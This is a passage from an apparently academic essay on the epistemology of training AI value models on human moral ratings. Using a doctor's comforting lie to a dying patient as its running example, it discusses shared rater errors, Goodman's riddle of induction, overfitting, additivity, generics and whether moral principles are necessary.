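If raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel. The majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, the majority of 11 is right 92%, and the majority of 25 is right 98%. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, and it depends on each rater doing better than chance. If each were right 40% of the time, the majority of 25 would be right only about 15% of the time.

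Now suppose the errors are partly shared. In 80% of cases nothing in particular misleads the raters, and each is right 85% of the time. In the other 20% something misleads them all, and each is right only 10% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. But the majority of 25 raters is now right in almost all the ordinary cases and almost none of the misleading ones. That makes it right about 80% of the time, and adding more raters, even a million, would not improve this.

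A value model's training has a similar effect. If one rater misreads a scenario and another clicks the wrong button, these errors tend to average out over many ratings, and the model may be more accurate than a typical rater. But if raters share an error, the model learns it just as it learns anything else they agree on. Testing the model on more ratings won't reveal the error, because the new ratings contain it too.

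Sinhababu describes a likely example of an error that many raters share. Researchers asked three groups of people how much they would pay to save different numbers of seabirds from an oil spill. The median answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. People make a similar mistake with bare numbers, often putting a million halfway between a thousand and a billion on a number line. This suggests that the answers reflect trouble with large quantities rather than a correct judgement that the number of birds hardly matters morally. Asking more people wouldn't correct the answers, and a value model trained on them would rate saving 200,000 birds as hardly better than saving 2,000.

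Some shared errors might affect the whole species. *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* (Clarke-Doane, 2015) discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's argument that evolution shaped our values, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if it pushed them towards moral truths that don't depend on us. Clarke-Doane thinks such arguments fail to undermine our moral beliefs. But if Street is right, recruiting raters from every country wouldn't remove the problem.

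Other shared errors are easier to find. People rating the doctor's lie might all assume that the patient will discover it, or that nearly every dying patient wants to know the truth. We can check such assumptions by asking patients and following what happens to them. We can also recruit raters who differ in upbringing, religion and experience of illness. Their agreement would be better evidence than agreement among the same number of similar people, because they are less likely to share a mistake.

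We also have to weigh a majority's judgement against our other evidence. Sinhababu imagines drawing a marble from an urn that contains 99 red marbles and one green one, in light so dim that colour vision is only 90% reliable. If the marble looks green, the chance that it is green is 0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1), or about 8%. Similarly, someone with very strong independent grounds for thinking a lie permissible could reasonably keep that view even if a majority that is right 90% of the time condemns the lie.

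This may help with a puzzle that Kornblith raises. When most of your peers disagree with you, you normally have strong reason to think you are mistaken. Yet moral reformers often face such a majority, and it is hard to believe they are all irrational. One possible explanation is that reformers sometimes have reason to think the majority's errors have a common source. If a million people accept slavery because they all grew up being told it was natural, their agreement is little stronger as evidence than the opinion of whoever told them.

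### If attitudes make actions wrong

So far we have assumed that an action can be wrong whatever people think of it. Constructivists instead believe that our evaluative attitudes make things right or wrong, much as our tastes make food delicious. If nearly everyone who eats a soup finds it delicious, it would be odd to ask whether they are all mistaken.

Schechter considers the view that an action is right if one's fully informed community would approve of it. Harman's challenge is much less troubling for a view like this, because approval is an ordinary psychological fact that already helps to explain what people say and do, so rightness needs no further explanatory role. Harman, who was never a moral sceptic, answered his own challenge in a similar way. According to Cline, he identified moral properties with certain descriptive ones. He was also a relativist, and the Stanford Encyclopedia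 of Philosophy quotes him as saying that there is empirical evidence for "relational" moral facts, which are roughly facts about what is right relative to some morality.

The simplest version of the view is that an action is wrong for a community if most of its members disapprove of it. The shared errors in our example would then not be errors, because there would be nothing beyond the raters' disapproval for them to get wrong. The approval claim and the rightness claim would be equivalent, so a value model that perfectly predicted a community's disapproval would also perfectly predict which actions were wrong for that community, including untried ones. But the view also implies that slavery was right wherever most people approved of it, which few people would accept.

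Asking what people would approve of if they were fully informed avoids some of these results. It also means that ratings can be wrong again. If raters condemn the doctor's lie only because they wrongly expect the patient to find out, their ratings don't show what they would think if they knew the facts, and more ratings from equally misinformed people wouldn't help. We could tell them the facts and ask again. But if moral truth doesn't depend on attitudes at all, no survey could settle the matter.

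We would also need to decide whose attitudes count. The doctors and patients interviewed in Bangladesh sometimes accepted deception that most of the Americans surveyed by Pugh and colleagues rejected. A relativist could say that the doctor's lie is wrong relative to one morality and permissible relative to another. A value model trained on both groups' ratings might give the lie a score in between, which would be correct relative to neither morality.

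## Which moral generalisation a set of rated cases supports

Suppose the raters never misjudge whether an action is wrong. They have rated 1,000 deceptions, including patients lying about their drinking and doctors lying to hide errors, and judged all of them wrong. None of these deceptions spared a dying patient distress.

"All deceptions are wrong" and "All deceptions are wrong, except those that spare a dying patient distress" both fit these verdicts perfectly. The two generalisations conflict over the doctor's lie, much as the additive model and the model with an interaction did earlier. Most people would feel that 1,000 deceptions judged wrong favour the generalisation without the exception, but it is surprisingly hard to say why.

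### Green, grue and grong

Nelson Goodman showed the difficulty with his "new riddle of induction". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006) introduces it with the plausible rule that instances of a generalisation confirm it, or make it more probable. If we have seen 1,000 emeralds and all were green, this confirms that all emeralds are green. Goodman then defines a new word. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Our 1,000 emeralds are also all grue, so by the same rule they confirm that all emeralds are grue, which implies that the next one we dig up will be blue.

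We can construct a moral counterpart. Assume that every action is either wrong or permissible. Call an action "grong" if it is wrong and of a kind that people have rated, or permissible and of a kind that nobody has rated. All 1,000 rated deceptions are grong. But if all deceptions are grong, the doctor's lie is permissible, because nobody has rated a lie of that kind.

One could object that "grong" is a trick because its definition mentions ratings. Goodman answered a similar objection to "grue", whose definition mentions a time. He defined a reverse term, "bleen", which applies to an object if it is blue and observed before now, or green and not observed before now. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue and observed before now, or bleen and not observed before now", and would think that "green" was the trick. Similarly, we can call an action "permong"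 if it is permissible and of a rated kind, or wrong and of an unrated kind. "Wrong" then means "grong and of a rated kind, or permong and of an unrated kind".

Norton (2003) argues in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that this symmetry is perfect only if we also translate the rest of our knowledge into the new vocabulary. We might then just have two notations for the same facts, as when physicists add a constant to a gravitational field and all the predicted motions stay the same. If we don't translate everything, we can use the facts that distinguish green from grue. On this view, Goodman refuted only those accounts of induction that can't use these facts, for example a rule that works for any predicate.

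In the moral case, the corresponding fact is that an action doesn't become permissible because nobody has rated its kind. We have every reason to believe this, but we didn't learn it from the ratings. It also rules out only artificial predicates that mention ratings, such as "grong". It doesn't rule out "wrong, except when it spares a dying patient distress", which some thoughtful people accept. The moral riddle is harder than the one about emeralds because people actually believe some of the competing generalisations.

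More ratings of the same kinds won't help us choose between the two generalisations. Both imply all 1,000 verdicts, so by probability theory the verdicts can't change how probable one is relative to the other. If you initially thought the version without the exception was three times as probable, you should still think so after a million such ratings. The ratings may make both more probable by eliminating other candidates, such as "deceptions that hide mistakes are permissible". A generalisation is projectible if its observed instances support its holding in unobserved cases. If only one of the two is projectible, something other than the ratings must explain why.

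### Why supervenience does not choose

Supervenience implies only that exact duplicates share a moral status. "All deceptions are grong" meets this requirement, because exact duplicates belong to the same kind. The generalisations with and without the exception also meet it.

*Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) gives an example of how much room supervenience leaves. We learn that someone broke a promise, and judge the action wrong. Then we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and judge it right. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our original view. Supervenience permits these reversals because promise-breakings that differ in these ways are not duplicates, but it would also permit us to keep the same judgement throughout. If our ratings covered only promises broken for no good reason, we couldn't use supervenience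 to work out how to judge one broken to save a life.

John McDowell argued that supervenience may leave even more open. In a passage Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, he writes that however many items a moral term applies to, there may be no non-moral way "of grouping just such items together". Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. If it is true of wrongness, no generalisation in purely non-moral terms will pick out all and only the wrong actions, however many ratings we collect. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* opposes the idea. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) explains that this objection relies on the principle that a word applies to things because of how they are.

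Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and notes that many non-moral words may be shapeless too. For example, pains may have only psychological features in common. So we can't assume that wrong actions form a non-moral pattern, or that they don't. Even if they do, many patterns may fit the rated cases, and we can't use supervenience to work out which one to extend to the doctor's lie.

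### Familiar words and simple rules

Goodman's solution to the riddle was entrenchment. He thought we should prefer generalisations whose predicates people have often used in past predictions, which favours "green" over "grue". This would exclude "grong", which nobody has used. Pretraining may give a value model roughly the same bias, since a language model learns which cases are similar from how people have used words. The model is therefore unlikely to group actions by whether they are "grong".

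However, "deception" and "white lie" are both well entrenched, and they suggest different verdicts on the doctor. We also have less reason to trust entrenchment in ethics than in science. If predictions about green things had kept failing, people would probably have stopped making them. Moral predictions aren't tested in this way. For centuries people condemned children as "illegitimate", and the word's long use gave nobody a good reason to think worse of the next such child. Goodman held that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other when we bring them into agreement, but people can also bring prejudiced rules into agreement with prejudiced judgements.

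Simplicity may not be enough to choose between generalisations. "All deceptions are wrong" is shorter than the version with an exception, but "All deceptions are grong" is just as short. Even if we use only ordinary words, "Never deceive anyone" and "Do whatever causes the least suffering" are both simple, and they may well imply different judgements about the doctor's lie.

It is also unclear why moral truth should be simple. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, sees no good reason to think it is, and so sees no merit in a rule that is simple but has no other support. To the objection that morality must be simple enough for people to understand, Makin answers that we judge particular cases without difficulty and without such rules, and that if we did have to form hypotheses about moral reality, it might turn out to be too complicated for us. As explained earlier, a simpler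 model may still predict better when data are limited, but that doesn't make it true.

### Natural kinds and explanations

Another response to Goodman is that we can generalise only about properties that are in some sense natural. If we find the melting point of one piece of pure gold, we can expect other pieces to melt at the same temperature, because they share a structure that explains it. Being grue involves no such structure, and depends partly on what people have observed.

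Deception may be a sort of natural kind, since every deception involves trying to make somebody believe something false. This could explain why deceptions have similar effects, such as a loss of trust when people discover them. If deception is a natural kind, "deceptions are wrong" would be a better candidate generalisation than "deceptions on Tuesdays are wrong". But suffering is at least as natural a kind as deception, so a generalisation with an exception for lies that prevent suffering seems reasonable too.

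We might look for moral kinds instead, using words such as "honest" and "cruel", which both describe and evaluate. Makin compares the rules "Don't lie" and "Be honest". If we think Jones follows "Don't lie" and then find that he approves of certain lies, we have to add an exception. If we think he follows "Be honest", we can keep the rule unchanged and conclude that he doesn't count those lies as dishonest. But a rule that fits new cases in this way does little to help us judge them. To apply "Don't be cruel" to the doctor, we would first have to decide whether the lie was cruel or kind, which is most of what judging it involves.

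Explanatory power is more promising, because it concerns why the rated actions were wrong. Suppose each of the 1,000 deceptions took away someone's control over a decision and also harmed someone. If they were wrong because people lost control over their own lives, the doctor's lie is probably wrong too, since the patient might have spent his last weeks differently if he had known the truth. If they were wrong because they did harm, the lie may be permissible. To distinguish these explanations, we need cases in which someone loses control but isn't harmed, or is harmed without losing control. Raters could supply these without judging a lie to a dying patient.

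Even so, we need some prior sense of what can explain wrongness. Makin illustrates this with Judith Jarvis Thomson's 2008 article on the trolley problem, which explains most people's verdicts by the principle that our duties not to harm are much weightier than our duties to help. The principle implies that a bystander must not turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Most people think he may, and Thomson suggests that they are too impressed by his merely turning a trolley. She also admits that the source of the principle still needs explaining. Makin asks why, in that case, we should treat the verdicts it explains any differently from the one she explains away. Most people found it obvious that the bystander may turn the trolley, just as it may seem obvious that the gruesomeness of a killing can't matter morally.

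### Do moral considerations add up?

Most value models settle such questions by assuming additivity at some stage. In the earlier example, the additive model gave the doctor's lie +1 because it assumed that sparing distress adds as much to a deceptive conversation as to an honest one.

Moral philosophers often reason in the same way. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) describes an example by James Rachels. One man drowns his cousin. Another man, who had set out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The second man seems to have behaved as badly as the first. Rachels infers that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally here, and so can't matter in euthanasia either.

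In *The additive fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan calls such reasoning a "contrast argument". According to Brown, he objects that it relies on the unstated assumption that value is additive. Without that assumption, a difference that doesn't matter between two would-be murderers might still matter a great deal between two doctors.

Brown's account includes a view inspired by Kant, on which it is better if a virtuous person is happy but worse if a vicious person is. Suppose a virtuous person's life has a value of 5 if happy and 1 if unhappy, while a vicious person's has a value of −4 if happy and −2 if unhappy. Happiness adds 4 in one case and subtracts 2 in the other, so we can't give it a single weight. Comfort might not have a single weight either. If it has value only when the doctor provides it honestly, the doctor's lie should score −2, like a deception that spares no distress, rather than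 +1.

Some philosophers defend additivity because it is simple and fits how deliberation feels, with considerations pulling us in different directions. But that feeling doesn't show that considerations are additive, because two considerations can oppose each other in every case while their strength varies from case to case.

Brown has a different defence, which is that Kagan's charge applies only to a careless definition of additivity. Suppose the value of "X and Y" were always the value of X plus the value of Y. Then "X and X" would have twice the value of X. But it is the same proposition as X, so every value would have to be zero. The problem is that X and Y can overlap, which leads us to count the common part twice. Brown's definition avoids this:

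v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(not-X or Y)

Let X be "the doctor deceives the patient" and Y be "the patient is spared distress". The last term is then the value of "either the doctor doesn't deceive the patient or the patient is spared distress", which needn't equal the value of Y. So this kind of additivity is consistent with the view about happiness and virtue, and with a score of +1, −2 or −3 for the doctor's lie.

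This saves additivity only by making it useless for predicting the score. The additive value model predicts +1 because it relies on the stronger assumption, which Kagan attacks. If many other pairs of features had turned out to add up, that would be some evidence that the assumption is roughly true for deception and comfort. Delphi did almost as well when its training left combinations out, which is mild evidence of this sort. It would be much better evidence if we knew that deception and comfort were like the features in those tests.

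### Fitting a curve to moral judgements

If raters can be wrong, fitting all their judgements is not clearly a good thing. Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, compares some moral theories to scientific models. These theories take the non-moral facts of a case as input and predict what is right or wrong. A modeller who keeps adding parameters to fit every data point will also fit the errors, which is called overfitting.

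Suppose the true rule is y = x, and we correctly record 0, 1 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, but mistakenly record 4 at x = 3. The curve y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/6 passes through all four points. At x = 5 it gives 15 instead of 5, so an error of 1 in the data leads to an error of 10 in the prediction. The line y = x misses the fourth point but predicts every new case correctly.

Powers thinks Kant's views on marriage look like a moral example of overfitting. Kant held that we must treat humanity in every person as an end and never merely as a means, yet he also accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. We can think of male superiority as an extra parameter that makes his theory fit the common judgement of his society that unequal marriages were fine, though Powers doesn't claim that Kant actually reasoned this way. The extended theory also implies that other inequalities between men and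 women, such as unequal incomes, are fine. The original principle was better, and the judgement about marriage was mistaken.

The trolley problem may tempt philosophers to overfit in the same way. The index of a 2022 book by Frances Kamm lists 25 trolley cases. In Kamm's Tractor Case, a deadly tractor is heading for the five people as well as the trolley, and if we turn the trolley away, the trolley will hit someone whose body stops the tractor. Powers suggests that we pay less attention to cases like this and more to those we can generate from a simple rule, such as "harm one person to save many". By that standard, the doctor's lie is a good case to learn from, because we can generate it from the rule "deceive someone to spare them suffering".

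Overfitting can be hard to detect in a moral model. A forecaster can check a prediction of clouds by looking at the sky, but we have no comparable way to check a judgement about when someone should turn a trolley. Scientists often hold back some of their data for testing. Powers doubts that ethicists have enough good judgements to do this, or would know which ones to hold back. Developers of value models have plenty of ratings, but the ones they hold back may contain the same mistakes as the ones they train on. Powers allows simplicity as a tiebreaker between models that are otherwise equally good, but we often can't tell whether they are. An exception that is a prejudice, such as "except for wives", complicates a principle in the same way as one that might be true, such as "except for lies that spare a dying patient distress".

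### Proposing a rule and checking it

Makin goes beyond warning about overfitting and criticises a common method in ethics, in which philosophers propose a rule, treat its agreement with our judgements about cases as support for it, and then use it to overturn the judgements that disagree. In his example, a Rule of Open Doors, "Do that which maximizes the opening of doors", happens to match nine-tenths of our moral judgements, but nobody would give up the remaining tenth because of it.

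He makes a similar point about humour. Someone might find a formula that correctly classified every joke we had ever laughed at. If we were unsure about a new joke, we might call it funny because of the formula, but we still wouldn't laugh.

These examples rely on a distinction between evidence and reasons. Paw prints and an overturned bin are evidence that a raccoon is in the house, but they aren't the reason why it is there. If telling a story would be wrong because it would hurt Jones's feelings, the hurt is the reason why it would be wrong. A rule's fit with our past judgements is evidence, like the paw prints. Makin thinks that moral knowledge requires seeing that an action is wrong in the light of the reasons why it is wrong, so we can't get it from that fit.

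The Rule of Open Doors is persuasive partly because we already believe that opening doors has no moral importance, and so put the rule's success down to coincidence. If a rule about suffering matched nine-tenths of our judgements, we might well doubt the remaining tenth. Makin anticipates this objection, and says he would have preferred to use the greatest-happiness principle as his example but didn't because too many people believe it.

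His argument is also weaker for untried actions, where we may have no firm judgement for a rule to overturn. Just as paw prints justify believing that there is a raccoon in the house, a good record on similar cases might justify believing that the doctor's lie is wrong, even if it gave us no insight into why. But we would need some reason to think that the record wasn't a coincidence, which brings back the problem of projectibility.

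### Principles that tolerate exceptions

*Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie, 2013) describes a dilemma that ethicists often face. They want to accept both a judgement about a case and a general principle that implies the judgement is false, so they must give up or revise one of them. But perhaps the principle allows exceptions, in which case it may not conflict with the judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle thought that moral generalisations hold only "for the most part".

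Thakral gives a recent version of this idea in *Moral principles as generics*. Generics are sentences such as "Tigers are striped", which remains true even if some tigers have no stripes. If "Lying is wrong" is a generic, it can be true even if the doctor's lie is permissible, and we don't have to add an exception for dying patients or change our minds about the doctor.

The drawback is that we can't infer from a generic how common the exceptions are. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true although only about 1% of ticks do, while "Books are paperbacks" seems false even though most books are. Someone who knew only that ticks carry Lyme disease would have little reason to think that a particular tick does. Thakral thinks the same applies to "Frogs jump", and that if we expect a frog called Kermit to jump, it is because we know that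 most frogs do. Likewise, we can't infer from "Stealing is wrong" how many thefts are wrong, and by itself it gives little support to a verdict on any particular theft.

This may be too pessimistic. Thakral also observes that "Stealing is usually wrong" means almost the same as "Stealing is wrong". If so, the principle carries some information about how common exceptions are, and gives some support to the belief that the next theft will be wrong. Thakral treats the observation as only suggestive, since adding "usually" would clearly change the meaning of the sentence about ticks. Moral principles may differ from one another in the same way. It is easy to think of permissible lies, but very hard to think of a permissible case of torturing a baby.

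Ratings can supply the numbers that a generic leaves out. If 900 of 1,000 rated lies were wrong and we know nothing else about a new lie, we can be about 90% confident that it is wrong too. But we know a good deal about the doctor's lie, so we should look at the 100 lies that were permissible. If people told most of them to spare someone suffering, the doctor's lie may well be permissible too. If people told most of them to surprise a friend on a birthday, we can learn little from them about the doctor's lie.

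## Whether a moral generalisation holds for merely possible actions

A count of lies covers only those that people have told. Even if all of them were wrong, we could still wonder whether a lie that nobody told would have been wrong. This matters because people often want a moral verdict before they act. If a value model gives the doctor's lie a low score and the doctor therefore tells the truth, the score is about an action that never happens.

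### Pennies and promises

Robinson (2008), in *Moral Principles Are Not Moral Laws*, gives an example of a generalisation that just happens to be true: all the coins in Robinson's pocket are pennies. It doesn't follow that the quarter on the desk would have been a penny if it had been in the pocket. The generalisation also doesn't explain why any particular coin in the pocket is a penny.

The principle that people ought to keep their promises, by contrast, also holds for merely possible promises. Robinson's neighbours are away, and someone else is feeding their cats, so Robinson has no obligation to feed them. But we can infer from the principle that if Robinson had promised to feed them, there would have been an obligation to do so. Philosophers call a statement about what would have been the case a counterfactual, and say that the principle supports it.

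Some moral generalisations are true only by accident, like the one about the coins. If every doctor who ever lied to a patient was hiding a mistake, "doctors' lies to patients are wrong" may be one of them. To judge an action that nobody performs, we need a generalisation that also holds for merely possible actions, like the one about promises.

A long run of similar verdicts gives us some reason to think that a moral principle explains them. Bhogal, in *Moral Principle Explanations of Supervenience*, observes that when many lies all turn out to be wrong, it is hard to believe that this is a coincidence and natural to explain it by a principle. Suppose that, without a principle, each lie would independently have a 90% chance of being wrong. The chance that 100 lies would all be wrong is then 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. If a principle makes every lie wrong, the chance is 1. So the verdicts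 are strong evidence against coincidence but, as with Goodman's riddle, we can't tell from them which principle is responsible.

### Summaries, laws and dispositions

Philosophers disagree about what a moral principle has to be to cover possible actions. Berker, in *The Explanatory Ambitions of Moral Principles*, argues that principles only identify the features that explain why particular actions are wrong, and don't themselves explain it. The principle about promises, for instance, is that necessarily, if an action breaks a promise, that makes it pro tanto wrong.

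Berker argues that if breaking a promise is enough to make an action pro tanto wrong, the explanation doesn't also need a moral principle about promises. We could weaken the principle to say only that breaking a promise is always pro tanto wrong, but then it wouldn't explain anything. Even a generalisation that holds necessarily may not explain its instances. Necessarily, anything that is red and round is red, but a ball isn't red because it is red and round.

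Principles might then be mere summaries of particular facts, such as the fact that this action was wrong because it broke a promise. Berker leaves that open. But the word "necessarily" means that the summary covers merely possible actions, unlike the generalisation about the coins. If deceiving a patient necessarily makes an action pro tanto wrong, then the doctor's lie would be pro tanto wrong whether or not the doctor tells it. But it is hard to find out whether the summary is true, because the doctor's lie is one of the cases it summarises.

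Fogal and Risberg, in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, raise a related difficulty. Suppose certain non-moral features of Matti fully explain why Matti is a good person, and Folke has the same features. We would all infer that Folke is good too, but if the explanation of Matti's goodness consists only of facts about Matti, it gives us no grounds to conclude anything about Folke. It would take a "modal miracle" for all such explanations to follow the same pattern in every possible situation. Berker could add a rule that the same features always have the same moral effect. Fogal and Risberg reply that on Berker's view this rule would be one more summary, and we would have no reason to expect it to be true.

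They themselves think principles are part of the explanation. A particular lie is wrong because it is a lie and because lying is wrong. The principle connects the lie to its wrongness, much as a law of nature connects a cause to its effect without being a cause itself. They think this answers Berker's charge that principles are redundant, because even a complete list of the features that make an action wrong leaves out the connection between those features and its wrongness.

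On this view, a law can hold even when nothing falls under it. Being crimson would make a thing red even in a world with no crimson things, and a law about deceiving dying patients could hold even if no doctor had ever deceived one. Fogal and Risberg also describe an alternative, on which wrongness belongs first to kinds of action, and a particular lie is wrong because it belongs to a wrong kind. When we say that lying is wrong yet widespread, we are talking about a kind, since no single lie can be widespread. On either view, old and new lies are wrong for a shared reason, and an inference from rated cases to new ones depends on that.

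Fogal and Risberg use necessary principles to explain supervenience too, but Bhogal doubts this works. Listing the position of every particle is a poor explanation of why a square peg won't go into a round hole, because the peg wouldn't have gone in however we had pushed it. Similarly, exact duplicates would share a moral status whichever moral theory was true, so the true theory doesn't explain why they do. A better explanation is that moral principles, whatever they are, hold necessarily and lead from non-moral facts to moral ones. But Bhogal thinks this is about as puzzling as supervenience, at least for people who believe that moral facts are entirely distinct from natural ones. If Bhogal is right, we can be much surer that some principle settles the status of the doctor's lie than we can be of any particular principle.

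Robinson denies that moral principles are generalisations. On one well-known theory, the laws of nature are the generalisations in whichever summary of everything that actually happens best balances simplicity and information. If moral principles were like that, they would depend on what people actually did, and so would the wrongness of actions nobody took. Whether the doctor's untold lie would have been wrong might then depend on which lies other people happened to tell. Robinson thinks the dependence goes the other way, because principles determine what is right in both actual and possible cases. Rules do this too. The baseball rule "three strikes and you're out" explains why a batter is out, and it also makes it true that the runner on first base would have been out if he had got a third strike.

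Robinson prefers the view that moral principles are dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, Robinson suggests, people have a power to bind themselves by promising, and a power to oblige others not to kill them. A dying patient might have a power to oblige the doctor not to deceive him, and he would have it even if no doctor ever considered lying. But a disposition can be prevented from having its usual effect, as when packing material keeps a dropped glass from breaking. We would still need to know whether the patient's distress prevents his power from obliging the doctor.

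Frederick (2014), in *Moral Laws, Laws of Nature and Dispositions*, replies that Robinson overlooks William Kneale and Karl Popper's suggestion that laws are necessary relationships. The law about promises would then be that, necessarily, anyone who makes a promise has an obligation to keep it, unless something such as fraud or coercion cancels the obligation. Suppose Tom promised to take Geri to the ball. The law implies that if Spike had made the promise instead, Spike would have had the obligation. Frederick adds that we can apparently restate any claim about a disposition as a claim about a law of this sort, so Robinson's preference for dispositions may be only verbal. If there is a real difference, it may favour laws, because some laws of nature, such as conservation laws, may not correspond to any disposition.

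Frederick is right that necessary laws support counterfactuals, but Frederick and Robinson disagree less than it seems. Robinson uses "law" to mean a generalisation, while Frederick uses it to mean whatever makes the generalisation true. Both therefore think that something must make a generalisation true. If we add "necessarily" to a generalisation, we assert that it covers possible actions but don't explain why it does, which is what Robinson wanted to know.

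Even if we knew that a principle against deception covered the doctor's lie, the lie could be pro tanto wrong and still be the right thing to do. Frederick accepts that we can't list in advance everything that might outweigh an obligation, and adds that when an obligation is outweighed we still owe something, at least an acknowledgement.

### Could moral principles have been different?

Most philosophers think that true moral principles are metaphysically necessary, which means that they hold in every possible world. Most also think that the laws of nature could have been different. Bhogal, in *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism*, finds this combination puzzling because morality and physics look so alike. Suppose Margot wrongly punches Kosta, and Hewan throws a ball and breaks a window. The punch might have been acceptable in a wrestling match, and a gentler throw might not have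 broken the window, but the same moral principles and physical laws would have applied.

Bhogal suggests that an action's features seem to make it wrong by themselves. If an action kills many people and saves nobody, we don't need to know about a further law to understand why it is wrong. And if moral laws were separate things that governed actions from outside, we would have to accept statements such as "if a certain abstract relation had been different, I should not comfort my partner in pain", which seems a bad way for a decent person to think. But if killing is normally wrong because of the nature of killing and of wrongness, no outside law is needed, and the principle couldn't have been otherwise. The idea that outside laws govern mass or electric charge seems less strange.

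David Enoch does not share these intuitions. He finds it natural to say that we ought to give to famine relief partly because of the principle that we ought to relieve suffering when we can. Bhogal offers the argument only as a possible motivation for the standard view, and is very unsure whether that view is true.

Gideon Rosen defends the opposite position, moral contingentism, in *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* (2021). On this view, some moral laws are like laws of nature, which could have been different but are still necessary in a weaker sense. Cannon (2025), in *Moral Contingentism*, counts law-based views as one of three kinds of contingentism. Such a view has a cost, because two possible actions could be alike in every non-moral respect and yet differ morally if different moral laws applied to them. Supervenience would hold only among worlds that share the same moral laws.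 According to Bhogal, Rosen's main claim is that contingentism isn't obviously mistaken. (The next section discusses Richard Swinburne's case for thinking that fundamental moral principles are necessary.)

The dispute makes little difference to most untried actions. Even if gravity could have worked differently, we know that a cup would have fallen if we had let go of it, because we are asking what would have happened under the actual laws. The doctor's lie is a similarly ordinary possibility. If a moral law covers it, we can conclude that the lie would have been wrong, whether or not other moral laws hold in distant possible worlds.

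Rosen thinks that the dispute also makes little difference to how we know moral facts. Critics worry that contingentism would make moral knowledge impossible. They ask how we could tell which world is ours if two worlds had all the same non-moral facts, but comforting lies to dying patients were wrong in one and permissible in the other. Rosen replies, in a passage Bhogal quotes, that such difficulties "retain whatever force they have regardless of how we classify the worlds". Someone who believes that moral principles are necessary will say that one of the two worlds is impossible, but still has to find out which.

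Bhogal mentions an exception. On some theories, you know something only if you wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Many philosophers also hold that any claim about what would be the case if something impossible were true is trivially true. If moral principles are necessarily true, a true one couldn't have been false, so anyone who believes it automatically meets this condition. That includes someone who believes it because they read it in a fortune cookie, so meeting the condition in this way is no sign of good evidence.

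Väyrynen raises a different objection to contingentism. He asks what gives the actual moral laws their authority over us if they could have been different. Bhogal suggests that Rosen's reply works here too. It is hard to explain why morality has authority over anyone, and claiming that the moral laws couldn't have been different doesn't make it easier.

### Can instances support a necessary truth?

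Even if moral principles are necessary, it can make sense to look for evidence of them in ratings. A necessary truth can't be false, but we needn't already give it a probability of 1, because we often don't know whether a statement is a necessary truth or a necessary falsehood. Someone who has done a long multiplication by hand can reasonably become more confident of the answer when a friend gets the same result, although the answer couldn't have been different.

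Mathematicians can also collect instances of a general claim. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and anyone can check that 10 = 3 + 7 and 12 = 5 + 7. But *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (Paseau, 2021) reports that when nothing else supports the claim, mathematicians mistrust such evidence more than most other evidence that falls short of proof. Perhaps the best reason for mistrust is that the instances people check are almost all small numbers.

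The best-known warning concerns how many primes there are up to a given number x. A good estimate is the logarithmic integral, which is the area under the curve 1/ln t between 0 and x:

li(x) = ∫₀ˣ dt / ln t

There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. PrimePages' *law of small numbers* explains that the estimate is too high for every value that anyone has checked, including all the whole numbers from 3 to a trillion. But in 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that the number of primes overtakes the estimate infinitely often. Stanley Skewes later showed that this first happens below 10^(10^(10^34)), and mathematicians have since reduced that limit to a number with a little over 300 digits.

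The pattern lasts so long because the fluctuations that break it grow extremely slowly. The estimate's error has a fairly steady part, which makes the estimate too high, and a part that fluctuates. Littlewood's proof shows that the largest fluctuations, relative to the steady part, grow at least in proportion to ln(ln(ln x)). This function has no upper limit, but it is only about 1.2 when x is a trillion and is still below 2 when x has 317 digits.

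A sample of ordinary actions could mislead us in a similar way. Suppose sparing someone distress always counts in favour of a lie, but everyday lies spare so little distress that the deception outweighs it. Raters who judged correctly would then call every everyday lie wrong. Even if a million such verdicts fit the generalisation "all lies are wrong", it would still fail for a lie that spared someone enough distress. Ratings on a scale would be more informative than a simple "wrong", because they might become less negative as the amount of distress spared increased. But we would have to assume that this trend continued beyond the rated cases.

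Baker (2024) now thinks that checking only relatively small numbers gives stronger support to claims about all numbers, having once thought that this bias left such claims with no support. Significant properties and boundary cases are more frequent among small numbers, so a general claim faces a more severe test there. For example, many claims about primes fail at once because of 2, the only even prime. Some false claims still survive this test. The numbers n¹⁷ + 9 and (n + 1)¹⁷ + 9 seem never to have a common factor greater than 1, but they do for a certain 52-digit n.

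Baker's argument doesn't carry over well to ordinary actions, because boundary cases are probably rare among them. Most everyday lies have little to justify them, which is why philosophers invent hard cases, such as the runaway trolley or the doctor who could save five patients by killing one. Thousands of ordinary conversations between doctors and patients might test a principle about deception less severely than a few dozen cases chosen for their difficulty.

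Littlewood proved from facts about the primes that the pattern must fail for some numbers, without using a larger sample or identifying a single number at which it fails. If moral principles are necessary in the way mathematical truths are, we might also be able to learn by reasoning what holds for actions nobody has rated.

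## Moral principles known by reflection

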